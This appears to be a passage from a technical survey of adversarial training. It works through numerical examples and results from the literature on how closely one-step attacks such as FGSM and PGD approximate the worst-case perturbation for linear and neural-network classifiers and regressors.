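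To measure how often the ordinary attack fails, Gowal and colleagues drew a million random three-class linear classifiers, with weights and biases uniform between −1 and 1, and attacked the input 0 at radius 1. When a successful perturbation existed, PGD with two restarts found one 96.16% of the time. It always succeeded when the input could be pushed into either wrong class, and succeeded 92.39% of the time when only one was reachable. The harder case is probably more relevant, since a good classifier leaves few wrong classes within reach.

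At large radii, a single step can raise the error almost as much as an exact attack would, even with more than two classes. Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM with ε = 0.25 on a linear softmax classifier for MNIST, which has ten classes. The error rose to 99.9%, so an exact attack could have added at most 0.1 percentage points.

### A suitable starting point

In a two-class linear classifier, the starting point affects only how far the attack must move the input, but in regression it can also change the direction. Suppose a model has one input with weight 1, its prediction is 0.2 too high, and ε = 1. Following the gradient of the squared error from the clean input raises the prediction until the error is 1.2 and the loss is 1.44, the true worst case.

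A random start can shift the prediction by −1 to 1. In 40% of random starts, it shifts the prediction down by more than 0.2, which makes the prediction too low, and the gradient then pushes it lower still. PGD ends with an error of −0.8 and a loss of 0.64. Taking more small steps cannot change this result, since every later gradient points the same way.

The risk shrinks as the number of inputs grows. With 784 equally weighted inputs that can together shift the prediction by 1, a random start typically shifts it by about 0.02, so an error of 0.2 almost certainly keeps its sign. Errors of around 0.02 can still change sign, but the two ends then give similar losses, 1.04 and 0.96.

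The clean start is reliable only because squared error is symmetric. Suppose instead that the loss is 1 per unit when the prediction is too high and 3 per unit when it is too low, as a shop might choose if running out of stock costs more than having too much. If the prediction is 0.2 too high, the clean gradient again pushes it up by 1, giving a loss of 1.2, but pushing it down by 1 would give 3 × 0.8 = 2.4. The two-ends theorem of Ribeiro and colleagues covers this loss, and an attacker can apply it by computing the loss at both ends and keeping the larger.

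In two-class classification, a random start causes trouble when the step is too short to cross the ball. FGSM-RS, as Wong and colleagues ran it, takes a single step of size 1.25ε. A pixel that starts at the wrong end of its interval has to travel 2ε and stops 0.75ε short. Measure positions in units of ε, with the worst end at 1:

- Pixels that start above −0.25 reach the worst end. This is 62.5% of them.
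- The other 37.5% stop somewhere between 0.25 and 1, at 0.625 on average.

The average final position is 0.625 + 0.375 × 0.625 = 0.86, so on a linear classifier, FGSM-RS lowers the margin by about 86% as much as FGSM, on average. For step sizes α up to 2ε, this ratio is 1 − (2 − α/ε)²/4, which is 75% for α = ε, 94% for α = 1.5ε and 100% for α = 2ε.

In the three-weight example from the proof, FGSM always flips the label, while FGSM-RS with α = 1.25ε flips it for about 60% of random starts. With thousands of pixels and no dominant weight, the effect of FGSM-RS varies much less between starts and stays near 86% of FGSM's, so training a linear classifier with FGSM-RS at ε = 8/255 is roughly equivalent to using FGSM at 6.9/255. There are separate reasons to use a random start for deep networks, but it has no benefit for a linear classifier. The PGD variant in AutoAttack begins with a step of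 2ε, so on a two-class linear model its first step reaches the worst corner from any start.

### A step that fits the ball

The gradient-sign step is specific to the max norm. *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2024) studies linear classifiers under attacks limited to stretched balls, which allow larger changes in some directions than in others, as described by a matrix Σ.

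The paper's main analysis uses the exact worst case, which lowers the margin in proportion to ε√(wᵀΣw). An appendix analyses training with a one-step "fast gradient method", which lowers the margin in proportion to ε wᵀΣw / ‖w‖₂. The two expressions agree when Σ is the identity matrix, which gives the ordinary Euclidean ball, but generally not otherwise. Comparing them directly is misleading because the appendix measures the size of a perturbation with the inverse square of Σ, while the main analysis uses the inverse.

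A fair comparison keeps the ball fixed. Suppose the ball is an ellipse that allows changes of up to 2 in the first input or 1 in the second, and the weights are (1, 1):

| Step | δ | Fall in margin |
|---|---|---|
| Along the gradient, out to the edge | (0.894, 0.894) | 1.789 |
| Fast gradient method of the appendix | (1.414, 0.707) | 2.121 |
| Exact | (1.789, 0.447) | 2.236 |

All three perturbations lie on the edge of the ellipse and need only one gradient. The fast gradient method reaches 95% of the worst case because it stretches the gradient once, while the exact step stretches it twice, by factors of 4 and 1. The difference may not matter much for training. Tanner and colleagues found that the two methods gave qualitatively very similar error curves, although the gaps between defence strategies were wider with the fast gradient method.

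The Euclidean formula also stops being exact when pixel values are limited. In the earlier clipping example, the clipped step lowered the margin by 0.135, while the best perturbation lowered it by 0.182. Finding the best perturbation still takes only one gradient. The attacker lengthens the gradient step until the perturbation has length ε after being clipped to the pixel limits.

Ordinary PGD also improves on the single clipped step here, even though the gradient never changes direction. If each step has length 0.02 and the attack shrinks the total perturbation to fit the ball before clipping it, the fall settles at about 0.176. Smaller steps bring it closer to 0.182. The extra steps gradually use the budget that clipping left over to change the other two inputs further.

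### A single output to push

Ordinary attacks on a two-class model try to lower one number, the margin. Some forms of adversarial training instead use a loss that measures how much the model's outputs differ between the clean and perturbed inputs, which the attacker tries to maximise. In a linear model with several outputs, a perturbation δ changes the outputs by Aδ, where each row of the matrix A holds the weights of one output. If the attacker maximises ‖Aδ‖², the squared Euclidean length of this change, the gradient is 2AᵀAδ. This is zero at δ = 0, so it gives FGSM no direction for a step from the clean input.

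Software may produce a direction anyway. Barron and colleagues show that when a loss compares two sets of predicted probabilities, standard code can return a small non-zero gradient even when the two are identical. FGSM would turn this rounding noise into a full-size step.

With a single output, starting away from the clean input is enough for one step to be exact. The loss is (w·δ)², and from almost any random start its gradient has either the same signs as w or the opposite signs. Both directions lead to corners where the loss is equally high, and a step of 2ε reaches one of them. With several outputs, more than one step can be necessary.

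Take A = diag(2, 1), which doubles the first input and leaves the second unchanged, and a Euclidean ball of radius 1. The worst perturbations are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), with a squared change of 4. Start from an equal mix of the two inputs. At each step, compute AᵀAδ, which multiplies the entries of δ by 4 and 1, and rescale the result to length 1:

| Steps taken | δ | Squared change in output |
|---|---|---|
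| 0 | (0.707, 0.707) | 2.500 |
| 1 | (0.970, 0.243) | 3.824 |
| 2 | (0.998, 0.062) | 3.988 |
| 3 | (1.000, 0.016) | 3.999 |

This procedure is power iteration, a standard way to find the input direction that a matrix stretches most. The matrix's largest singular value is the amount it stretches that direction. PGD becomes power iteration when its step is so large that the previous position no longer matters. In this example, each step multiplies the ratio of the first entry to the second by four. If A were diag(2, 1.9), each step would multiply the ratio by only 1.11, and PGD would need many more steps even though the model would still be linear.

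Under the max norm, PGD may fail to find the largest change even with unlimited steps. Let the rows of A be (1, −0.5) and (0, 1), with ε = 1. At the corner (1, 1), both gradient entries are positive, so PGD stays there, even though the squared change is only 1.25, compared with 3.25 at (1, −1). With steps of size 2ε, PGD gets stuck at (1, 1) or (−1, −1) from 27.5% of random starts.

Finding the perturbation that most changes a linear model's output is NP-hard in general. In *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann list which versions are tractable. With a Euclidean ball and a Euclidean measure of output change, the largest singular value gives the maximum change. With a max-norm ball and the same Euclidean measure, the problem is NP-hard. It is tractable if the attacker measures only the output that changes most, because each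 output is then a separate linear problem that one sign step solves. Attacking each rival class separately works for the same reason.

Roth and colleagues also connect power iteration to the training of deep networks. A ReLU network is exactly linear within each region of inputs that activate the same units. Their theorem assumes that the whole perturbation ball lies inside one such region, that the attack's step size grows without limit, and that the attack loss is a norm of the difference between clean and perturbed scores. Under these assumptions, PGD training is equivalent to penalising an operator norm of the network's local matrix, that is, the largest output change that a perturbation of norm 1 can cause.

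They use this result to explain why networks trained against one gradient step remain vulnerable to iterative attacks, because one round of power iteration generally approximates the most damaging direction poorly. Extra steps can therefore matter even when the network has no curvature. The argument applies less directly to cross-entropy, which the theorem doesn't cover. With two classes, cross-entropy always pushes the true class's score down and the rival's up in equal measure, so in a linear model the gradient's direction stays the same and later steps have nothing to correct. With three or more classes, the relative weights on the rivals change as their probabilities change, so a later gradient can have different signs from the first even though the model is linear.

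## What does the exact inner solution change when a linear model is trained?

The closed form for the worst perturbation turns adversarial training of a linear model into an ordinary minimisation with no attack inside it. For two-class classification with a decreasing loss h, what remains is

minimise over w and b:  (1/n) Σᵢ h( yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) − ε‖w‖∗ )

For squared-error regression, with rᵢ for the prediction error on the clean input, it is

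minimise over w and b:  (1/n) Σᵢ ( |rᵢ| + ε‖w‖∗ )²

Under the max norm, ‖w‖∗ is the sum of the absolute weights, which we write as ‖w‖₁.

If h is convex, both objectives are convex in the weights, so every local minimum is a global one. For any fixed perturbation, the loss of a linear model is a convex function of w, and the maximum of convex functions is also convex.

FGSM training minimises the reduced classification objective without using its formula. With the perturbation held constant, the weight gradient on one example is h′(m − ε‖w‖₁)(y x − ε sign(w)), where m − ε‖w‖₁ is the worst-case margin. This is also the gradient of the reduced objective wherever no weight is zero. Training on the formula directly avoids computing the attack gradient, so each update needs no more gradient computations than in ordinary training.

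### A penalty inside the loss

The term ε‖w‖₁ looks like L1 regularisation, which adds λ‖w‖₁ to the training loss to keep the weights small. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that adversarial training instead subtracts its penalty from the margin, inside the loss, so the penalty can fade once the model is confident.

With the logistic loss, perturbing an example adds a pull towards zero on each non-zero weight, with strength ε/(1 + e^m′), where m′ is the example's worst-case margin. The strength is 0.5ε at a margin of 0 but only 0.007ε at a margin of 5. An added L1 penalty pulls with strength λ at any margin, so Goodfellow and colleagues call L1 regularisation the more "worst case" of the two. They also warn that if the model cannot reach good margins, the adversarial penalty does not fade and adversarial training makes the underfitting worse.

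The same factor multiplies the part of the gradient that fits the data, so the data-fitting and penalty terms shrink together. If some weight vector classifies every training example correctly under attack, scaling it up drives the worst-case loss towards zero, and the weights grow without limit. Adding an L1 penalty to the loss keeps the solution finite.

Goodfellow and colleagues also compared the two methods on MNIST with a maxout network, a deep network whose units output the largest of several linear functions. Adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25. An L1 coefficient of 0.0025 on the first layer, a hundred times smaller, was already too large and left the error on the training set above 5%. This is weak evidence about linear models, because in a deep network an L1 penalty on one layer also overestimates the damage an attacker can do. (Their printed formula for adversarial logistic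 regression multiplies ε‖w‖₁ by the label y. That is right for y = +1, but for y = −1 it would reward large weights.)

### The lasso and a default radius

In regression, the matching method is the lasso, which minimises the mean squared error plus λ‖w‖₁ and tends to set many weights to exactly zero. Expanding the square in the adversarial objective gives

mean of rᵢ²  +  2ε‖w‖₁ · (mean of |rᵢ|)  +  ε²‖w‖₁²

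The middle term is a lasso penalty whose coefficient depends on the size of the errors. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* proves that adversarial training and lasso have the same solutions, for a suitable λ, when the outputs are non-negative, the features have mean zero, and the weights are small enough. Under these conditions, no prediction exceeds its output value, and the mean absolute error equals the mean output whatever the weights are. The middle term therefore becomes an ordinary lasso penalty. On a dataset of 442 diabetes patients with ten variables, the coefficients of the two methods followed almost the same paths as the regularisation grew stronger.

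A practical benefit of the varying coefficient is that ε does not have to change when the outputs are rescaled. If the outputs change from kilograms to grams, the errors and the weights grow by a factor of 1,000 and all three terms grow by a factor of a million, so the same ε gives the same fit. In the lasso, the squared error grows by a factor of a million but the penalty grows by a factor of only 1,000, so λ has to change. For the same reason, a good λ depends on how noisy the outputs are, which is usually unknown, whereas a good ε does not.

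This makes a default radius possible. Training sets every weight to zero exactly when ε is at least

maxⱼ |Σᵢ xᵢⱼ yᵢ|  /  Σᵢ |yᵢ|

where xᵢⱼ is the value of feature j in example i. To find the default, we replace the outputs yᵢ with random Gaussian noise, compute this ratio, repeat many times, and take the 95th percentile. If the real outputs were pure noise, training at this radius would return an all-zero model about 95% of the time. When the outputs do depend on the features, a similar radius, three times the ratio computed on the actual noise, comes with a bound on prediction error of the same order as the lasso's with a well-chosen λ. Ribeiro and colleagues dropped the factor of three because the bound is conservative and the smaller radius worked better in practice.

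Adversarial training and the lasso differ more at small radii. For one training example with a single feature x = 1 and output y = 1, the worst-case loss is (|1 − w| + ε|w|)². The minimum is at w = 1, a perfect fit, for any ε below 1, and at w = 0 for any ε above 1. The lasso instead shrinks the weight gradually as λ grows, to 1 − λ/2.

The same jump occurs when there are more features than examples and the examples are linearly independent. For this case, *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* gives a threshold radius below which the solution is the perfect fit to the training data with the smallest dual norm. Changing ε below the threshold doesn't change this solution, so a radius that is too small leaves the model fitting all the noise in the data. The lasso, by contrast, approaches a perfect fit only as λ goes to zero.

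### Exact attacks can still mean slow training

*Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) noted that although the regression problem is convex, solving it was "still quite inefficient". The difficulty is in the outer minimisation. The absolute values in ‖w‖₁ give the objective a kink wherever a weight is zero, and max-norm training tends to set many weights to exactly zero.

Suppose that near zero the objective has slope +0.1 for positive values of one weight and −0.1 for negative values, and that the learning rate is 0.05. Each step then moves the weight by 0.005, so a weight that starts at 0.001 alternates between −0.004 and 0.001 indefinitely. It settles only if the learning rate shrinks, which also slows the rest of training.

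After k iterations, the guaranteed error of gradient descent on FGSM examples shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. Ribeiro and colleagues improved this for classification by moving the kink out of the objective. They add a variable t that stands in for the attacker's effect on the margin:

minimise over w, b and t:  (1/n) Σᵢ h( yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) − t )  subject to  t ≥ ε‖w‖∗

We leave out a scaling constant. A larger t only raises the loss, so the best t equals ε‖w‖∗ and the solution is the same as before. The objective is now smooth if h is. After each gradient step, the algorithm moves w and t to the nearest point that satisfies the constraint. Under the max norm, this projection shrinks every weight's magnitude by the same amount and sets a weight to zero if it would otherwise change sign. The bouncing weight in the example would therefore land on zero and stay there.

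| Method | Guaranteed error after k iterations | Iterations for a tenfold smaller error |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on FGSM examples | order 1/√k | 100 times as many |
| Smooth reformulation | order 1/k | 10 times as many |
| Smooth reformulation with acceleration | order 1/k² | about 3.2 times as many |

Acceleration here means reusing part of the previous step. The projection adds little computation to each iteration, since it mainly involves sorting the weights. These rates are worst-case guarantees, but the new methods also converged faster than FGSM training on MNIST with ε = 0.01. All of the methods, including FGSM training, use the exact worst-case perturbation, so the difference in speed comes entirely from the outer minimisation.

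The smooth reformulation does not carry over directly to regression, because |rᵢ| adds another kink for each example. Ribeiro and colleagues instead use the fact that (a + b)² is the smallest value of a²/η + b²/(1 − η) over η between 0 and 1. With a = 1 and b = 2, for example, η = 1/3 gives 3 + 6 = 9. Splitting every squared sum this way turns the problem into ridge regression, which penalises squared weights and has a standard solution. Each example and each weight has its own coefficient, and the algorithm alternates between solving the ridge problem and updating these coefficients. In one comparison, plain gradient descent on the closed form came within 10⁻⁶ of the minimum after 10,000 iterations, while a version of the new solver came within 10⁻¹⁰ after 100.

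### The wheat genome and other datasets

The largest test was predicting a wheat trait from 55,067 genetic markers, with only 504 wheat lines to learn from. The new regression solver finished in under five minutes, while CVXPY, a general-purpose tool for convex problems, had not converged after a day. The small number of examples helps the new solver because it can solve each ridge problem with a 504 × 504 matrix instead of a 55,067 × 55,067 one.

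The gap was much smaller on smaller problems. With 30,000 parameters, the new solver took 42 seconds, while CVXPY took 165 seconds with its default settings and 100 seconds with the commercial solver MOSEK. The wheat result is evidence about how practical adversarial training is for large linear problems, but it provides little evidence about FGSM because both solvers work from the closed form.

At the default radius, the wheat model reached an R² of 0.35, against 0.38 for a lasso with λ chosen by cross-validation (trying many values on held-out data). The interquartile ranges, 0.27 to 0.46 and 0.27 to 0.41, overlap almost entirely, so the default radius did about as well as the search. R² is the share of the variation in the outputs that a model explains, and it is negative if the model does worse than always predicting the mean.

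Ribeiro and colleagues made the same comparison on seven other datasets, with clean test inputs and under a max-norm attack of radius 0.2:

| Dataset | Adversarial training, clean | Lasso, clean | Adversarial training, attacked | Lasso, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.18 | −0.37 |
| Diabetes | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Diamonds | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| House sales | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
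| Pollution | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| US crime | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Wine | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

Adversarial training did at most 0.05 worse than the lasso on clean inputs and 0.03 to 0.55 better under attack on every dataset. Part of its advantage under attack probably comes from choosing the lasso's λ by cross-validation, which picks the value that predicts clean data best. Because the two methods are closely related, a lasso with a larger λ might have done better under attack.

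### Step sizes that never settle

Recent theoretical work has found further problems with the outer minimisation. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) analyses gradient descent with a constant learning rate on the reduced logistic objective under the max norm. If some linear classifier gets every training example right under attack, the weights grow without bound, but their direction converges to the one with the largest worst-case margin for weights of a given Euclidean length.

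Convergence is extremely slow. After t steps, the distance from the final direction is at most of order ln ln t / ln t, and Feng and Paudice show that it shrinks at this rate on a dataset of two points. The ratio is about 0.19 after a million steps and 0.12 after a trillion.

In ordinary logistic regression on separable data, a large learning rate makes the loss fluctuate at first, but it eventually falls steadily, whereas in adversarial training the loss can rise at infinitely many steps. On any one dataset, the adversarial loss still falls roughly as 1/t in the long run, but no single rate holds for all datasets. For any radius and any number of steps, there is a dataset on which the loss is still a fixed distance above its minimum after that many steps.

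Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ₂-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, found a similar problem in regression under the Euclidean norm, where the model trains on one new example at a time. In ordinary least squares without noise, a small enough constant learning rate brings the weights steadily closer to the best solution, but no constant learning rate guarantees this in the adversarial version. Up to constant factors, the adversarial version's loss evolves as it would in ordinary least squares with a learning rate and a ridge penalty that both change during training.

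### Refitting the model between attacks

Another problem arises if training updates the weights too far before computing a new attack. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, treat adversarial training as a game between an attacker and a defender, and compare two ways of playing it:

- With alternating best responses, the attacker computes the exact worst perturbation for the current weights. The defender then refits the model completely on the perturbed data, and the cycle repeats.
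- With "optimal adversarial training", the defender puts the closed form into the loss and minimises the result, so the perturbation changes along with the weights.

Their model is a linear classifier trained with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), and a penalty on squared weights. They assume that each feature has mean μ in one class and −μ in the other, and that the features are independent given the label. They call a feature non-robust if |μ| is at most ε, because the attacker can then move its class means to or past zero.

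If a feature has μ = 0.01, ε = 0.02 and a positive weight, the attacker shifts its mean in the positive class from 0.01 to −0.01. A model refitted to this data gives the feature a negative or zero weight. If the weight is negative, the attacker shifts the mean to 0.03 instead, and the next refit makes the weight positive again. Balcan and colleagues prove that the weights of non-robust features never keep the same sign from one round to the next. The weights never converge if there are enough such features, ε is more than twice their means, their variances are bounded and the weight penalty is large enough.

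The game nevertheless has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only their own. The equilibrium weights are unique, and they are zero for every non-robust feature. In one equilibrium, the attacker shifts each non-robust feature just far enough to bring its class means to zero, so the defender gains nothing by using it. Minimising the reduced objective also gives these features zero weight.

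Balcan and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with 2,000 features. One feature matched the label 70% of the time and was too strong for the attacker to flip. The others were weak and non-robust, with μ = 0.01, but together they predicted the label almost perfectly. Alternating best responses produced a model with 100% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. Optimal adversarial training reached 70% clean and robust accuracy.

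This is a smaller problem for ordinary adversarial training than the paper's title suggests. Ordinary training computes a new attack before every weight update, and for a linear model, one gradient step at a fixed perturbation is also a step on the reduced objective. The paper's MNIST experiment, on telling 0s from 1s at ε = 64/255, is consistent with this. With one weight update per attack, the two methods had similar robust accuracy. With two updates, the alternating method's accuracy fell by 10 percentage points, and with three, by almost 20. The similarity at one update follows from the gradient formula, although the paper calls it surprising.

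### What linear theory leaves out

Much of the theory of adversarial training starts from the reduced objectives. For example, *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) replaces the inner maximum with the dual norm before its main analysis. Sabelli solves the inner problem explicitly at every step and says that finding the best way to compute adversarial examples is not the main goal.

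This approach suits questions about the outer problem, such as how the radius acts as a regulariser or how much clean accuracy a model loses on given data when it is trained to be robust. In the synthetic example, the drop from 100% to 70% comes from the data, because only one feature can withstand an attack of that size and it is right 70% of the time. Some of these ideas extend beyond linear models. *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation* (2026) builds on a result that describes adversarial training of two-class classifiers in general as regularisation that penalises a kind of length of the decision boundary.

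Substituting the closed form removes any error in the inner maximisation, so the reduced objectives can't be used to study such errors. Under the conditions that make FGSM exact, the attack finds the maximum loss whatever the linear model's weights are. In a deep network, the size of the attack's error depends on the weights, so training can change it.

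## How far from the worst case can one step be in a non-linear network?

In a deep network, the input gradient varies across the perturbation ball, and its entries can change sign. FGSM uses only the gradient at the clean input, so it can miss the worst perturbation. How far it falls short of the worst case depends on how well that gradient predicts the loss elsewhere in the ball.

### The 2γ bound

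If g is the gradient of the loss at the clean input x, the linear approximation of the loss at x + δ is ℓ(x) + g·δ. The FGSM step maximises this approximation exactly, with a predicted gain of ε Σ|gᵢ|, but it may not maximise the loss itself.

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measure the quality of the approximation by its largest error anywhere in the ball:

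γ = max { |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − g·δ| : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }

We can use γ to bound how much any perturbation can change the loss. It also limits how far the loss under the perturbation that FGSM returns, δ′, can fall below the loss under the worst perturbation, δ*.

1. The loss at δ* is at most ℓ(x) + g·δ* + γ, because the approximation is off by at most γ.
2. FGSM maximises the linear term, so g·δ* is at most g·δ′.
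3. The loss at δ′ is at least ℓ(x) + g·δ′ − γ.

Together, these steps show that FGSM's loss is within 2γ of the maximum. If the loss is linear in the input, γ is zero, so FGSM is exact.

Qin and colleagues measured γ on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. It was of order 10 in networks trained against one or two attack steps, and of order 0.1 in networks trained against four or more. A γ of 0.1 guarantees that FGSM comes within 0.2 of the highest loss. A γ of 10 gives no useful guarantee, since guessing uniformly among ten classes gives a cross-entropy of only 2.3. The true values may be higher, because γ is the largest error over the ball and a search with 50 gradient steps can miss it.

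If the loss is twice differentiable and its second derivative along any direction is at most H in absolute value, then by Taylor's theorem the error at δ is at most half of H times the squared Euclidean length of δ. That squared length is largest at the corners of the max-norm ball, where it equals dε², so γ is at most ½Hdε².

Halving the radius divides this bound by four but only halves FGSM's predicted gain, ε Σ|gᵢ|. FGSM therefore gets relatively closer to the worst case as the radius shrinks, as long as the gradient is not zero. However, the bound grows with the number of pixels. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, ½dε² is about 1.5, so H would have to be below 0.07 to guarantee a γ of 0.1.

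The Taylor argument does not apply directly to ReLU networks, whose gradients jump wherever a unit switches on or off. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found experimentally that shorter perturbations have smaller approximation errors in these networks too.

### Exact without being linear

FGSM can be exact even when γ is large, because it uses only the signs of the gradient. If no partial derivative of the loss is zero at the clean input or changes sign in the ball, the corner that FGSM picks is the worst perturbation.

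To see why, start from any perturbation in the ball and change its entries to FGSM's values one at a time. Each change moves an entry in the direction of its partial derivative's sign, which stays the same along the way, so the loss never falls. After d moves the perturbation is at FGSM's corner, and its loss is at least as high as at the start. Since the starting point was arbitrary, no perturbation in the ball has a higher loss than FGSM's.

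For example, take two pixels, ε = 1 and a loss that changes by

0.1δ₁ + 0.1δ₂ + 5 max(0, δ₁ + δ₂ − 1)

FGSM moves to (1, 1), where the linear approximation predicts a rise of 0.2 but the actual rise is 5.2. The bound therefore allows FGSM to fall short of the worst case by as much as 10. In fact, FGSM reaches the worst case exactly, because both derivatives are positive throughout the ball.

The requirement that no derivative is zero at x matters for ReLU networks. The function max(0, δ − 0.5) never decreases, but its slope at δ = 0 is zero, so FGSM returns the clean input. The same happens on the flat part of the squared hinge loss.

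Some non-linear networks satisfy the condition by construction. If the activation function is strictly increasing, all weights after the first layer are positive, and each pixel's first-layer weights share one sign, then brightening a given pixel always moves the score in the same direction. Ordinary image classifiers don't have these constraints, and whether a brighter pixel favours "cat" or "dog" usually depends on the pixels around it. With 3,072 pixel values, some derivatives probably change sign in most balls of practical size. One step still comes close to the worst case if only near-zero derivatives change sign.

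### Overshooting and going the wrong way

FGSM's loss can be too low for two reasons, which correspond to the two γs in the bound. The true loss may be lower than predicted at the point FGSM picks, or higher than predicted somewhere else. Two small functions built from ReLUs show each case, with one input and ε = 1. Both give the change in loss from the clean input:

- Overshoot: δ − 3 max(0, δ − 0.5)
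- Wrong direction: 0.5δ + 4 max(0, −δ − 0.5)

| | Worst case | FGSM | PGD from the clean input, small steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overshoot | 0.5, at δ = 0.5 | −0.5, at δ = 1 | close to 0.5, near δ = 0.5 |
| Wrong direction | 1.5, at δ = −1 | 0.5, at δ = 1 | 0.5, at δ = 1 |

In the first case, the loss rises until δ = 0.5 and then falls twice as fast. FGSM steps over the peak and ends at a lower loss than on the clean input. PGD with steps of 0.1 reaches the peak after five steps and then moves back and forth between 0.5 and 0.6, where the loss is at least 0.3 above its clean value. Smaller steps stay closer to the peak.

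In the second case, the slope at the clean input is positive, so both attacks move to δ = 1 and stay there. The worst perturbation lies on the other side of a dip in the loss, so no number of steps from the clean input will find it. Below δ = −0.5 the slope is −3.5, so an attack that starts there reaches the worst perturbation. A random start falls in this region a quarter of the time, so at least one of ten random restarts succeeds with a probability of 94%.

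Huang, Menkovski and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Performance Gap between FGSM and PGD Adversarial Training*, attribute the difference between FGSM and PGD to curvature along the FGSM direction. They measure this curvature as the length of the change in the gradient between the clean input and the FGSM point, and argue that the two attacks' perturbations become identical as it goes to zero. The measured curvature is nonzero in the overshoot example, where the slope changes from 1 to −2. In the wrong-direction example, the slope is 0.5 at both points, so the measured curvature is zero. The two attacks agree there, but both miss the worst case by 1.0.

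### The case that networks are nearly linear

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed FGSM because they suspected that such failures were rare. They hypothesized that neural networks are "too linear to resist linear adversarial perturbation". ReLU and maxout units are piecewise linear by design, because this makes networks easier to train. Sigmoid units are curved, but practitioners tune them to operate mostly in the middle of their range, where they are almost linear.

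The error rates under attack fit the hypothesis. At ε = 0.25, FGSM made a maxout network misclassify 89.4% of MNIST test images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. At ε = 0.1, it made a convolutional maxout network misclassify 87.15% of preprocessed CIFAR-10 images.

These rates show that FGSM often finds an adversarial example, not that it finds the worst one. A perfect attack could have raised the MNIST network's error by at most another 10.6 percentage points, but the rates don't limit how much further it could have raised the loss, which is the quantity the inner maximisation maximises. On a network where FGSM mostly fails, a better attack could also raise the error by much more.

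Theory later confirmed the hypothesis for networks with random weights. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, studied networks with one hidden layer and d inputs of typical size 1, so that the whole input has a Euclidean length of √d. With high probability:

- the output is of order 1;
- the length of its gradient is also of order 1;
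- for smooth activations, the second derivative in any direction is at most of order 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors.

A step of length about 1 along the gradient is therefore enough to change the sign of the output, and the gradient barely changes along the way. With 3,072 input dimensions, this step is about 1/55 of the input vector's length. The theorems cover smooth activations and ReLU, for widths that are large but not exponential in the input dimension. In experiments with more than 50 input dimensions and 50 hidden units, a gradient step of suitable size flipped the output's sign for every input tested.

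*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the result to ReLU networks of any fixed depth, provided that no layer is too narrow compared with the widest. It also showed that the limit on depth is necessary, because very deep random networks can compute a nearly constant function, which has no adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removed the upper limit on width and allowed a much broader class of activations.

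Bubeck and colleagues prove that the gradient is almost the same throughout a small Euclidean ball. By the argument behind the 2γ bound, one gradient step then changes the output nearly as much as any perturbation in that ball could. Montanari and Wu prove near-linearity only along the gradient direction, which is enough to show that the step succeeds, but not to rule out that another direction would change the output more.

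The max norm also causes difficulty because Bubeck and colleagues establish near-linearity only at distances much smaller than √d, while a corner of a max-norm ball of radius ε lies at distance ε√d, which grows as fast as √d when ε is fixed. For smooth activations, their estimate for the change in the gradient there is proportional to ε, up to logarithmic factors. This estimate is small when ε is small, but it does not vanish as the number of inputs grows.

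A more basic limit is that these results are for untrained networks, which nobody deploys. Bartlett and colleagues left open whether trained networks keep this near-linear behaviour. Bubeck and colleagues point out that adversarially trained networks can resist one-step attacks while remaining vulnerable to multi-step ones.

### Measuring linearity with random noise

Andriushchenko and Flammarion needed a measure of local linearity that they could compute cheaply during training. They defined gradient alignment as

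average of cos( ∇ₓℓ(x), ∇ₓℓ(x + η) )

over inputs x and over random points η drawn uniformly from the ball. The cosine is 1 when the two gradients have the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

They proved that a convolutional network with one hidden ReLU layer and random weights has an alignment of at least 0.5 at any radius, in the limit of many filters and image patches. Roughly, this is because each unit is on half the time. Even if x and x + η were unrelated, half of the units that are on at x would also be on at x + η, which gives a cosine of 0.5. At small radii, far fewer units switch and the bound is close to 1. For ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image classifier, they measured an alignment of 0.85 before training, although one-step training can later destroy it.

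High alignment does not guarantee that FGSM works, because random points of the ball are very different from its corners. Take the overshoot example again, but let the loss depend on the average change of 3,072 pixels, each of which may move by up to 1:

s − 3 max(0, s − 0.5), where s is the average of the δᵢ

Under uniform random noise, the changes mostly cancel, and s has a standard deviation of 1/96. The gradient changes direction only where s exceeds 0.5, which is 48 standard deviations away, so any feasible number of random samples would give an alignment of exactly 1. But FGSM moves every pixel up by 1, which raises s to 1 and lowers the loss by 0.5.

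If the wrong-direction example is changed in the same way, a random start leads to the right corner only if its average is below −0.5. This is just as unlikely, so the success rate for ten restarts falls from 94% to practically zero.

FGSM can be exact even when gradient alignment is low. The gradients (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1) have a cosine of only 0.2, but their signs agree, and FGSM is exact if the signs stay the same throughout the ball. Alignment is also an average over inputs, so it can be high even when the gradient changes completely on a minority of them.

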